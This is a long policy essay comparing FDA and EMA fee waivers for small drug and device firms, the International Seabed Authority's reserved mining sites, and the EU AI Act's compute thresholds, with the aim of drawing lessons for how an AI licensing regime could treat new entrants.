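The FDA can waive a fee to protect public health, to remove a significant barrier to innovation, or because a small business is submitting its first application. JD Supra's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PDUFA Waivers, Reductions, and Refunds* lists three conditions for the small-business waiver: the company must have fewer than 500 employees, it must have no approved drug on the market, and neither it nor any affiliate may have submitted an application before. The agency generally refuses waivers on the other two grounds to companies whose working capital, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million. *Money for Nothin'*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, calls the small-business waiver by far the most common kind the firm sees companies request.

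FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* says that affiliates' employees count towards the 500. Otherwise, a large company could avoid the fee by putting each new drug into a tiny subsidiary. Under the FDA's waiver guidance, two businesses are affiliates if one controls the other, directly or indirectly, or has the power to, or if a third party controls both or has the power to. A 40-person company controlled by a drug maker with 5,000 employees therefore does not qualify for the waiver. Start-ups that look independent can also be affiliates. If one investment fund controls two of them, the first to apply may use up the waiver for both.

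Companies lose the waiver at 500 employees, but this gives them little reason to stay smaller. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, a company of that size has an annual payroll of $75 million, and the fee is about 6% of that. The waiver also applies only once, so a company cannot keep benefiting by staying small, as a French firm with 49 employees could. The drawback of a single waiver is that a company whose first drug fails must pay the fee for its second, although it may be no richer than before.

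None of the three conditions measures wealth. This may do little harm in medicines, since few companies with under 500 staff and no product are rich. But an AI developer can raise billions of dollars with a few hundred employees, so an AI licensor that copied the American test would waive fees for some of the best-funded applicants in the industry.

### Medical devices: tiers for risk and revenue

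The FDA's fees for medical devices do depend on a firm's revenue, as well as on the device's risk. Makers of the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, and FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* gives the standard fee for 2027 as $636,732. Makers of most moderate-risk devices only have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the standard fee is $28,653. Small businesses pay a quarter of each fee, or $159,183 and $7,163 respectively.

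To count as small, a company and its affiliates must have had gross receipts below $100 million in the latest tax year, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). A company with receipts of up to $30 million pays no fee for its first premarket approval application. A company that outgrows the $100 million limit pays $477,549 more for its next such application. At a 10% profit margin, it would recover that with $4.8 million in extra sales, which is less than 5% growth, and it pays the higher fee only in years when it applies.

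Every company, regardless of size, also pays a yearly fee to register each establishment ($13,785 in 2027) unless it gets a waiver. In 2026 the FDA offered the waiver to small businesses with receipts of no more than $1 million that could prove financial hardship, such as active bankruptcy, and show that they had paid the fee the year before. A new company cannot have paid the previous year's fee, so the waiver helps failing firms survive but doesn't help new ones enter the market.

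The equivalence route probably helps small firms more than any of these discounts. A firm that uses it can rely on the safety record of a similar device that a competitor has sold for years, and avoid most of the cost of proving safety from scratch. A company whose device resembles nothing on sale can't use this route, and even if the device carries only low or moderate risk, the standard fee for classifying it is $191,020, nearly seven times the fee for an equivalent one.

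### Europe: cheap advice and postponed fees

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for all EU member states, and the European Commission then grants or refuses a single authorisation. The agency has had an office for small and medium-sized enterprises since 2005. Its staff explain the rules, hold briefing meetings with companies and arrange the translation of product information into every EU language. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

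New fee rules have applied since 1 January 2025. Under EMA's *Fees for human medicines*, small companies get 90% off scientific advice, in which the agency's experts comment on a planned trial or development programme. For "orphan" drugs, meaning those for rare diseases, small companies pay nothing for the advice or the licence application. For other drugs, the agency postpones the application fee until the final decision, and the company then has 45 days to pay.

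The agency may cancel the postponed fee if it refuses the drug or the company withdraws it, provided the company took the agency's scientific advice into account in developing it. This is better designed than a plain waiver because successful applicants still pay, once they have an approved drug to raise money on, and so do unsuccessful ones that ignored the advice. The rule can spare small firms the fee on a failed application, when they can least afford it, and it rewards them for seeking the agency's advice.

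After approval, small and medium-sized companies get 40% off their annual fees, and firms with fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets pay nothing, according to EMA's *Annual fees payable to the European Medicines Agency*. A small company that applies under contract for a larger one gets no discount. If a larger firm buys the applicant partway through, the fee postponement ends. If a company fails to report that it has been sold, the agency will reclaim any discount it received after the sale, according to EMA's *Fees payable to the European Medicines Agency*.

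According to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), 91.4% of the agency's income came from evaluating medicines and related business, and 8.3% came from the EU budget. Larger companies therefore bear most of the cost of the discounts for small firms. Under the fee regulation, published on EUR-Lex, fees should be proportionate to the agency's work, so relief for small firms is a deliberate departure from charging each applicant what its own review costs.

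Many firms use the system. EMA (2026) counted 1,922 registered small and medium-sized enterprises in 2025, of which 38% had fewer than ten employees. From 2021 to 2025 they made 710 of 3,085 requests for scientific advice (23%) and 243 of 675 requests for the equivalent advice on orphan drugs (36%). They also received 33 of the 72 places in a scheme that gives promising medicines early support. Their share of orphan requests may be higher partly because that advice is free, but they also get a 90% discount on ordinary scientific advice, so the likelier reason is that small companies concentrate on rare diseases.

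Far fewer small firms apply than register. They have submitted 297 applications since 2005, or about 15 a year, including those for veterinary medicines. Many of the registered firms are consultancies or have drugs still in development, and others presumably license their drugs to large companies, which then apply. Small firms account for around 20% of initial applications for human medicines, and 64% of theirs succeeded between 2021 and 2025. The head of the agency's committee for human medicines says advice improves their chances and shortens assessments. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't compare similar companies with and without advice, and better-prepared companies may be more likely to ask for it.

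### Why familiar firms can still be faster

Fee waivers would matter less if older companies got through the review faster regardless. In 1997 the economist Mary Olson reported that characteristics of the firm, as well as the drug, helped explain review times. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues later traced older companies' faster reviews mainly to familiarity and early entry.

A simple calculation shows how familiarity can help without any lobbying. Suppose reviewers expect one in ten applications from unknown companies to contain a serious error, and hold this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten such applications. After n error-free applications from the same company, they put the chance of an error in its next one at

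1 / (10 + n).

The chance that an application has a problem is 10% for a newcomer, 5% for a company with 10 clean applications behind it, and 2% for one with 40. If reviewers redo the whole analysis whenever the chance exceeds 5%, the newcomer gets the longer review, even if it is just as careful as the others. The reviewers are using their time sensibly, and ordering them to treat everyone alike would mean either checking established companies more than necessary or checking newcomers too little.

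The applicant learns as well, so a company that has filed 40 applications knows which tables reviewers look for and which shortcuts they reject. The finding that familiarity grew after mergers does not fully separate the two explanations, because the merged firm gains the other's experienced staff along with its history at the agency. The distinction matters for an entrant, which can hire people who know the FDA but has to build its own record there.

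Entering early also brings an advantage because delaying the first drug for a disease deprives patients of more treatment than delaying the second. Suppose a drug would help 60,000 patients who have no other treatment. Each month of review means 60,000 patient-months without treatment. A second, equally good drug would also help 60,000, but 45,000 of them already do well on the first, so a month's delay means the loss of only 15,000 patient-months. If another month of checking is as likely to uncover a hidden danger in either drug, an agency that cares only about patients will check the second for longer, and the first company will keep the market to itself in the meantime.

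Patient groups strengthen the effect, because they campaign hardest for the first treatment for a disease. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* describes this political pressure, which eases once the loudest patients have something to take. An AI licensor might behave the same way, since customers and politicians would press it harder to approve the first model of a new kind than the fifth.

A fee waiver affects neither mechanism. Europe's cheap advice may help with the first, because the agency will be more familiar with a company that has already discussed its trial design with it. Neither Europe nor the United States does much about the second, and it is not obvious that they should if the later drug really does help fewer people.

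### What expires every five years

The best-known sunset clause in medicines licensing is in the American fee law, which Congress has renewed six times since 1992. The current version ends on 30 September 2027. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* explains that the agency's authority to collect the fees expires with the law. If Congress did not renew it, companies would still need a licence, because the approval requirement has no end date, but the office that issues licences would lose much of its funding.

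RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts base revenue from the fees at $1.52 billion for 2027, before inflation and other adjustments. The Chamber of Commerce credits the fees with shortening reviews from an average of more than 29 months when the fees began to a current median of 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. More staff would presumably have had a similar effect whoever paid for them, but the fees largely funded them.

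Entrants have a lot to lose from a lapse. If a start-up spends $5 million a month while it waits, one extra month costs it more than the entire application fee, so a well-funded agency is worth more to it than the waiver.

The FDA negotiates each renewal with the companies that pay the fees. In the current round, three trade associations represented the drug industry: PhRMA, whose members are mostly large drug makers; the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, which has many small ones; and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association. Patients and consumer groups attended separate meetings. The round began with a public meeting in July 2025, and by 20 May 2026 the FDA (2026) had told the patients and consumer groups that the negotiations were closed. It did not invite written comments from the public until August.

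The agency must send the package to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). A letter in the Congressional Record (2022) shows that in the previous round it sent proposed statutory text along with the list of performance goals. Legislators can change that text, but they get it late and face a deadline. In 2022 the president signed the renewal on 30 September, the last day of the old law. After November's elections, Hobbs noted in *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) that the industry still needed to help get the next renewal through a Congress that Democrats will control.

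### The 2026 bargain

The proposed agreement would run from October 2027 to September 2032. Its most disputed fee term began as an FDA proposal to charge companies $10 million for running a drug's first human trial outside the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). Industry got this changed to a discount. A company would pay half the application fee if its application includes data from at least one US-based phase 1 trial that started after 1 October 2027. A company that went abroad instead would therefore lose a discount of about $2.3 million rather than pay a $10 million penalty.

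The industry also influenced a new fee on orphan drugs. These drugs treat rare diseases and are exempt from the application fee, but a company can later extend a drug's approval to a common disease. The FDA proposed a charge for the first such extension. Al-Faruque (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports from the minutes that industry asked for half the full fee and no charge for later extensions, and that the agency accepted the half fee two days later.

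Small foreign companies would fare worst under the proposal. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the first-application waiver would go only to applicants organised under the law of an American state. A Danish start-up would have to pay up to $4.6 million, while an otherwise identical one from Boston would not. The Danish company might avoid the fee by applying through an American subsidiary, if Congress adopts this definition rather than a stricter one. MedTech Dive reports that the device industry's parallel agreement would also limit small-business waivers to American firms and would raise registration fees for foreign ones. However, Knobbe Martens' *FDA to Hold Public Meeting on Proposed Medical Device Review Recommendations* also lists small-business fee relief among the agreement's terms.

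All of these fee changes need legislation, and Congress had not passed it by the time of the elections.

### Does the deadline help entrants?

The case for the deadline is that it forces everyone to review the system. Without one, the FDA would have little reason to publish minutes of its talks with industry, or to let outsiders examine how often it refuses drugs that it later approves. The new agreement commissions an independent assessment of how often this happens. It also adds meetings about factories before a company applies and after an inspection, which should be most useful to firms that have never been inspected.

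The review covers fees, staffing and deadlines, but not whether a given class of drug needs approval at all or how much evidence the agency should demand. At a meeting in April, participants again told the FDA (2026) that the agreement had no measures of whether the fees were producing faster and safer drugs for patients. The independent assessment is due to finish in March 2032, two months after the next package would have to reach Congress if the calendar stays the same, but an interim report in 2030 could still inform the talks.

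One objection is that a fixed expiry date gives established firms leverage, because they know years ahead when the agency will need their agreement and can afford to send the same experts to every round. The FDA's financial reserve shows how this leverage could grow. Industry wanted to reduce the reserve to between 9 and 11 weeks of spending, while the agency held out for 10 to 12, warning that low fee income might coincide with a government shutdown. With a smaller reserve, the agency would run short of money sooner after a missed deadline and would have more reason to settle.

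The 2026 round supports part of this objection, since industry clearly had enough leverage to get a penalty replaced with a discount. But a $10 million penalty would have been a far heavier burden for a start-up than for a multinational, so the trade associations probably served small firms as well as large ones. The restriction on foreign start-ups fits the Trump administration's wish to bring drug development back to the United States better than it fits a plan by incumbents to block rivals. The restriction does show a drawback of sunset clauses that their supporters tend to overlook. Protections for entrants also come up for renewal, and a government with other priorities can trade them away.

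The drug law is also unusually easy to renew because a lapse would hurt both sides, since the FDA would lose money and companies would wait longer for decisions. If an AI licensing requirement were itself due to expire, developers that disliked it would only have to delay its renewal, while incumbents that profited from it would lobby for an extension. Legislators who want regular reviews without that contest could copy the American arrangement and let only the funding expire, but the regulator would then periodically need the industry's help to pay its staff.

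### The cost that no waiver covers

The fee is a small part of what approval costs. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that drug companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug they get approved, including spending on drugs that fail. The estimate relied on confidential data from large companies, and many critics think it is too high. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median cost of a single pivotal trial, the kind that supports an approval, was $19 million. Even by that much lower benchmark, waiving the fee saves about a quarter of the cost of one trial, and most drugs need several trials of different kinds.

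Neither agency excuses a small company from proving that its drug works. Some drugs, such as those for rare diseases, need smaller trials, but this depends on the disease and how many patients are available, not the company's size. Small companies get help paying the regulator and, in Europe, planning their evidence, but they still bear most of the fixed cost. They cope partly by selling promising drugs, or themselves, to large companies before the expensive trials begin. This keeps new drugs coming but does little to create new rivals for the incumbents.

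Anyone who wants to license AI on this model, as the Certified Safe proposal does, has to decide what would replace the clinical trial. Automated tests that run in a day would cost very little, and a fee waiver might remove most of the burden. But showing convincingly whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon could require a real trial. Recruits would be randomly assigned to work with or without the model, under supervision for months, in a laboratory with harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. Such a trial might cost millions of dollars regardless of the developer's size.

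The AI version could be cheaper for entrants for two reasons. First, much of the cost of a first trial goes on designing the tasks and training the supervisors, and other developers could reuse both, whereas every new drug needs new patients. Second, a developer that builds on a model someone else has already tested might only have to test what it changed, much as a medical device maker can rely on evidence from an equivalent device. But a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, so a licensor would have to establish which changes are safe to ignore before it let small developers rely on the incumbents' results.

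## Seabed mining: an international agency that licenses firms and reserves sites for latecomers

The International Seabed Authority reserves some mining sites for newcomers, whereas drug regulators in America and Europe help them mainly by charging them less. It is also one of the few international bodies that license companies directly, so its record is useful for assessing proposals for an international AI licensor.

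The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments concluded in 1982 and which took effect in 1994, created the International Seabed Authority. The Authority controls mining in "the Area", the treaty's name for the seabed outside any country's jurisdiction. Most interest is in polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. They lie on flat parts of the ocean floor, above all in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. In March 2026 the Authority had 172 members and 57 staff posts (International Seabed Authority, 2026), but the United States has never joined.

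### How a company gets a contract

Under the treaty, a company can apply only if its home state sponsors it. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. A sponsor must ensure through its own laws that the company keeps to its contract, but it is not liable for damage the company causes if those laws were reasonably adequate.

A commission of experts examines the application and advises the Council, a body of 36 member states. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which revised the mining part of the treaty, makes approval nearly automatic once the experts recommend it. The Council can then refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of those groups have four members each, so two members of one such group can block a refusal.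 If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, the application normally counts as approved, a protection against delay that the FDA does not give drug companies.

The International Seabed Authority (2024) charges $500,000 per application, whatever the mineral. It refunds any money it does not spend on the review, but has no waiver for small firms. The fee is probably a minor obstacle. The 1994 Agreement let some early explorers qualify by showing that they had spent at least $30 million, and the fee is less than 2% of that. Contractors also pay a yearly supervision charge, which the Authority set at $47,000 per contract in 2013. A draft decision from the International Seabed Authority (2025) would raise it to $100,000.

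Every contractor must report on its work by 31 March each year, undergo a fuller review every five years, and pay to train people from developing countries. A start-up's subsidiary has the same duties as a large state-owned company. In 2025 the expert commission named three contractors whose performance needed continued attention. Two of them, from Kiribati and the Cook Islands, hold sites reserved for developing countries, and the parent company of the third had gone bankrupt. These cases fit the idea that uniform duties are hardest on contractors with little money, but three are too few to prove it.

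### Reserved sites and limits on holdings

An applicant for an ordinary site must propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value. The applicant must also submit all its data on both parts, including maps, samples and the metal content of the nodules. The Authority then has 45 days to reserve one part, and the applicant explores the other. GSR, the seabed-mining arm of a Belgian dredging group, applied this way in 2012.

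The method is the same as having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Suppose the whole area is worth $10 billion. An applicant that divides it into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion risks being left with the smaller one, while an even split guarantees it $5 billion. The Authority does not need to know what either part is worth, as long as it can tell which is better. The applicant must submit all its data, because the method would fail if it could hide what it knew. A latecomer therefore gets both a site and the results of surveys that the applicant paid for.

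The treaty reserved these sites partly for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. If the Enterprise does not want a site, a developing country may apply for it. A company sponsored by a developing country may also apply if that country or another developing country effectively controls it. The original treaty also required member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine and contractors to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms.

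The anti-monopoly provisions limit how much seabed one sponsoring state's contractors can hold. That state's nodule sites may not cover more than 30% of a 400,000-square-kilometre circle around the proposed site, or 120,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of England. Across the whole Area, the limit is 2% of the seabed open to ordinary applicants. The Area covers about half the ocean floor, and 2% of it is almost 4 million square kilometres, so only the local limit is likely to matter. The Authority can waive both limits if it finds that the state would not monopolise mining or shut other states out.

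Neither limit applies to reserved sites or to minerals other than nodules. China sponsors five contracts, more than any other country, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Only two count towards the limits, and they are in different parts of the Pacific.

### What the 1994 Agreement removed

The United States rejected the treaty in 1982 because of its mining provisions, and most other industrial countries held off on ratifying it. In July 1994, a few months before the treaty took effect, the UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement, which overrides the treaty wherever the two conflict. The resolution adopting it refers to "a growing reliance on market principles" and to the hope that every country would join. Under the Agreement, member states no longer had to finance the Enterprise, and contractors no longer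 had to sell it technology. The Agreement also abolished production limits and the conference at which members were to review the whole system. The Enterprise still has only an interim director-general within the Authority's secretariat.

The Agreement kept the reserved sites but gave certain rights over them to the companies that had contributed them. Such a company has first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise at the site. If the Enterprise has not applied for the site within 15 years, the company may apply for it, provided it offers to include the Enterprise as a partner. That period starts when the Enterprise becomes independent or when the Authority reserves the site, whichever is later. It has not yet begun, because the Enterprise is not yet independent.

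The Agreement gave more favourable terms to pioneer investors, mostly state-backed organisations that had explored the seabed and registered their claims before the treaty took effect. It treated their exploration plans as already approved and counted the $250,000 they had paid at registration as their fee. Seven of them received contracts in 2001 and 2002.

An exploration contract lasts 15 years. The Authority must extend it by up to five years at a time if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if mining would not yet be profitable. In March 2026 the Council granted six of the seven pioneers a third extension, which lets them hold their sites until 2031, 30 years after they received them. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed outside national waters commercially, according to the Congressional Research Service's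 *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*.

In early 2026 the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force, 19 of them for nodules. Seven of the nodule contracts cover reserved sites, and their sponsors are Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China. Singapore is among the world's richest countries per head, and China has the second-largest economy. The treaty does not define a developing country or provide a test for when a state stops being one. A state can keep its eligibility for reserved sites indefinitely, whereas emerging growth companies on the American stock market lose their privileges after five years at most.

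### The partnerships with small states

Nauru's contractor, NORI, and Tonga's, TOML, are subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm formerly called DeepGreen. DeepGreen also agreed to provide services to Marawa, Kiribati's contractor. The Cook Islands partnered with GSR to take up the half of GSR's area that the Authority had reserved.

Critics object that foreign companies have used small countries to obtain sites that the treaty reserved for the countries themselves. GSR gave up half its area and then helped to explore that half. TMC gained access to sites that others had already surveyed. The anti-monopoly provisions could not have stopped TMC, because they exclude reserved sites and count holdings by sponsoring state. Even on ordinary sites, a parent with subsidiaries in three countries would count as three separate holders. Under the FDA's affiliate rule, which treats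 companies under common control as one, it would count as a single holder.

The partnerships can also leave a country dependent on one firm. In March 2025 Marawa told the Authority that its agreement with DeepGreen had ended, and later asked to suspend its obligations until it found another partner. Kiribati kept its contract but could do little with it. In December Marawa was still negotiating, and its five-year review was on hold.

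Nauru argued for the partnerships in 2010, when it proposed that the Authority seek a legal opinion on sponsors' liability. It said that it lacked the money and technology to mine the deep seabed, and that countries in its position could take part only by working with private companies, much as others rely on foreign investment. Without such partnerships, many of the reserved sites might have stayed idle after the 1994 Agreement removed the Enterprise's funding. The reserved sites also helped a new competitor get started, since TMC was itself an entrant in an industry made up largely of state agencies, though the treaty's drafters had a different kind of competitor in mind.

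In a 2011 opinion, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that developing countries generally owe the same duties as rich ones when they sponsor a company, because companies might otherwise seek sponsors of convenience. If poor states had lighter duties, any rich company could take advantage of them by setting up a subsidiary in one.

Nauru was right that somebody else had to pay for exploration. The defence is weaker on the treaty's other condition, that a developing country should effectively control the company, because the Canadian parent decided in 2025 to seek a different licensor for many of the same sites.

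### The American route

TMC's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied that year to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to explore and mine. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the applications cover many of the areas in the group's contracts with the Authority. NOAA issues permits under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, and the Trump administration has sped up the process.

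Delay explains the move better than fees do. The Authority has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines, so its contractors have permission to explore but not to mine. A government research institute can wait for years, but a company that depends on investors and has no mine may run out of money. The difference in fees is too small to explain the move, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 970.208* sets the American fee for an exploration licence at $100,000, only $400,000 less than the Authority's.

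By the end of the July 2026 session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to mine can demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. Nauru did so in 2021, but the Council missed the 2023 deadline. It would then have had to consider an application on the treaty's general terms, but any approval would have been provisional, which would have made a mine hard to finance.

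In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether TMC's subsidiaries were still complying with their contracts. NORI and TOML took the Authority to the tribunal in mid-2026, arguing that the process was unfair. On 18 July the tribunal allowed the inquiry to continue but ordered the Authority to respect the companies' right to due process. That month the Council extended NORI's contract by five years, after the Authority found that NORI met the criteria for renewal. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace International called the extension a "dangerous precedent".

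The extension rule made it hard for the Council to refuse NORI unless it found that NORI had broken its commitments. The rule protects contractors from arbitrary decisions by the regulator, but in this case it protected a contractor whose parent, TMC, was preparing to work outside the system. TMC now keeps the exclusive rights it holds through the Authority, which exclude other companies working under the Authority, while it seeks American permission for many of the same sites.

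In January 2026 TMC USA filed the first application to combine exploration and mining, according to Ocean Mining Intel, and NOAA published it in August. On 30 September the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a challenge to NOAA's certification of an exploration application. The campaigners argue that NOAA gave the public none of the relevant documents to review. On 9 November TMC said that it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other firms are also applying, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which passed an early stage of NOAA's process in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application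 in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

An American permit may be worth less than a contract with the Authority. The treaty forbids its members to recognise claims to the Area's minerals made outside its rules, so a company with only an American permit could have trouble finding ships, processing plants or buyers in member states. Mondaq's *Navigating the legal depths of deep sea mining* notes that nobody has settled what happens when an American licensee and one of the Authority's contractors claim the same piece of seabed.

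### Correcting a treaty, and leaving it

The Council and the Assembly of all members must approve any amendment to the treaty's mining provisions, and three-quarters of the members must then ratify it. With 172 members, that means 129 ratifications, and the amendment takes effect a year later. Members would have to follow this procedure to make the anti-monopoly limits count holdings by corporate group. They could address the partnerships more easily, because the treaty leaves the detailed criteria for sponsorship to the Authority's own regulations.

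The same procedure protects latecomers. A contractor that dislikes the reserved sites does not get a chance every five years to negotiate them away, as the American drug industry does with fee terms. But timing matters a great deal. In 1994, industrial countries got the treaty's strongest protections removed while they could still refuse to join, and the United States stayed out anyway. Seventeen members have still not ratified the Agreement that made those changes, although they take part under arrangements based on it.

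The treaty requires a review of the system every five years. In July 2025 the Authority's members could not agree on a proposal for conducting it and postponed the question for a year. If they miss the deadline, nothing happens comparable to the lapse of American drug fees when Congress misses its deadline.

Regulations can be quicker to change. In July 2013 the Council amended its rules on nodule exploration and applied the changes provisionally from the same day (International Seabed Authority, 2013). But the Council has to adopt such rules by consensus, so any of its 36 members can block them, and disagreement over important issues has left the mining rules unfinished.

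This rigidity would do more damage in AI, because smaller firms soon cross a fixed compute threshold as computing costs fall. If costs halve every two years and an amendment takes eight, a threshold that cost $100 million to reach at first will cost about $6 million to reach by the time the amendment takes effect. It would be better to put the number in a regulation that a technical body could change by majority vote, and to have the treaty fix only the threshold's purpose and who must review it.

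The reserved sites would be harder to copy in AI licensing because they depend on the Authority granting exclusive rights to a limited number of places. A licensing agency that capped the total computing power used for training could set part of it aside for newcomers, but an ordinary safety licence doesn't divide up a limited supply, so there would be no share to reserve.

Better drafting would not stop countries and companies from avoiding the seabed treaty. A member can leave on a year's notice, and a company can work through a subsidiary in a country that never joined. If the United States stayed outside an AI licensing treaty, most of the leading developers could avoid its duties while their challengers in member countries had to comply, and no waiver for small firms would make up for that. Members could respond by closing their markets to unlicensed models. That threat should matter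 more to an AI company that already has customers in those countries than to a mining company that has nothing to sell yet.

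## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold, its revision and relief for small companies

The European Union already regulates AI developers through access to its market. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, takes effect in stages, and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. The Act imposes duties on these developers but doesn't require a licence, so they can release a model without prior approval, and enforcement comes afterwards. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

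With no waiting period, the Act affects entrants mainly through fixed compliance costs, and a compute threshold decides who bears most of them.

### The two tiers

The basic tier covers all general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary.

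The heavier tier covers models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models, including open-source ones, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

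Neither threshold is very expensive to cross. Nvidia's H100 chip, on sale since 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, and 10^23 operations cost $140,000. Staff, data and failed experiments are extra and can cost more than the final run, but a start-up with $100 million of funding can now enter the same tier as Google. Unlike the recent American state laws, the Act has no revenue test to keep such a company out.

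A provider that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. Developers a few years behind the leaders should have the strongest case, because the legal test compares their models with the most advanced ones. Those keep improving while the threshold stays the same. Unless it is revised, the threshold will cover more and more models that do not meet the legal test, and each small developer will have to pay for evidence to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

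The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the heavier tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test scores and number of users, and presumes a large effect on the market once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure such use, because a model's bias can do much more harm when the model is widely used. Most entrants have few customers, so a test of reach would spare them. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

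### Companies that modify a model

Most start-ups adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that these changes can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards, but that the companies making them are too numerous and varied for a uniform rule.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million at the prices above. If the original has systemic risk and the company cannot find out how much compute it took to train, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

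The test exempts almost every start-up that fine-tunes a large model, but compute is a poor measure of danger, since removing safeguards takes far less compute than the threshold. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. This would track the risk more closely, but every company that fine-tunes a model might then have to run tests to learn whether it was exempt.

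Williams and colleagues expect that policymakers will have to require the original developers to guard against harmful modifications, and warn that those developers could become too restrictive. A start-up might then escape the Act's duties but still lose the right to adapt the model its business depends on.

### Why the line drifts

Growth in training compute is one of two trends making the threshold outdated. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. EU lawmakers agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. If growth had continued at that pace for three years, the largest training runs would now be 64 to 125 times bigger than they were then.

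Meanwhile, developers need less compute for the same result. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it halves 4.5 times in three years, so a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train at the end of 2023 would need about 4 × 10^23 now.

The right threshold therefore depends on its purpose. The Commission should raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, because 10^25 is far below the largest training runs. If the aim is to cover every model as capable as the leaders of 2023, the Commission should lower it by a factor of more than 20. That would apply the rules to developers who spend well under $1 million on a training run, including many that have only just started.

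Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would raise the threshold to 10^26, because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They add that the regulator has limited staff, and that a capability can become less dangerous as society builds defences against it. The argument about defences is reasonable for cyberattacks, where companies can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. It is less convincing for biological weapons. A model that can help an untrained person make such a weapon may be just as dangerous three years later, when many more developers can afford to build one like it.

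Developers now seldom disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models each threshold covers. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 and only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, above 10^26. The totals are certainly higher now. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. On that forecast, raising the threshold tenfold would roughly halve the number of models covered, but the number would keep growing.

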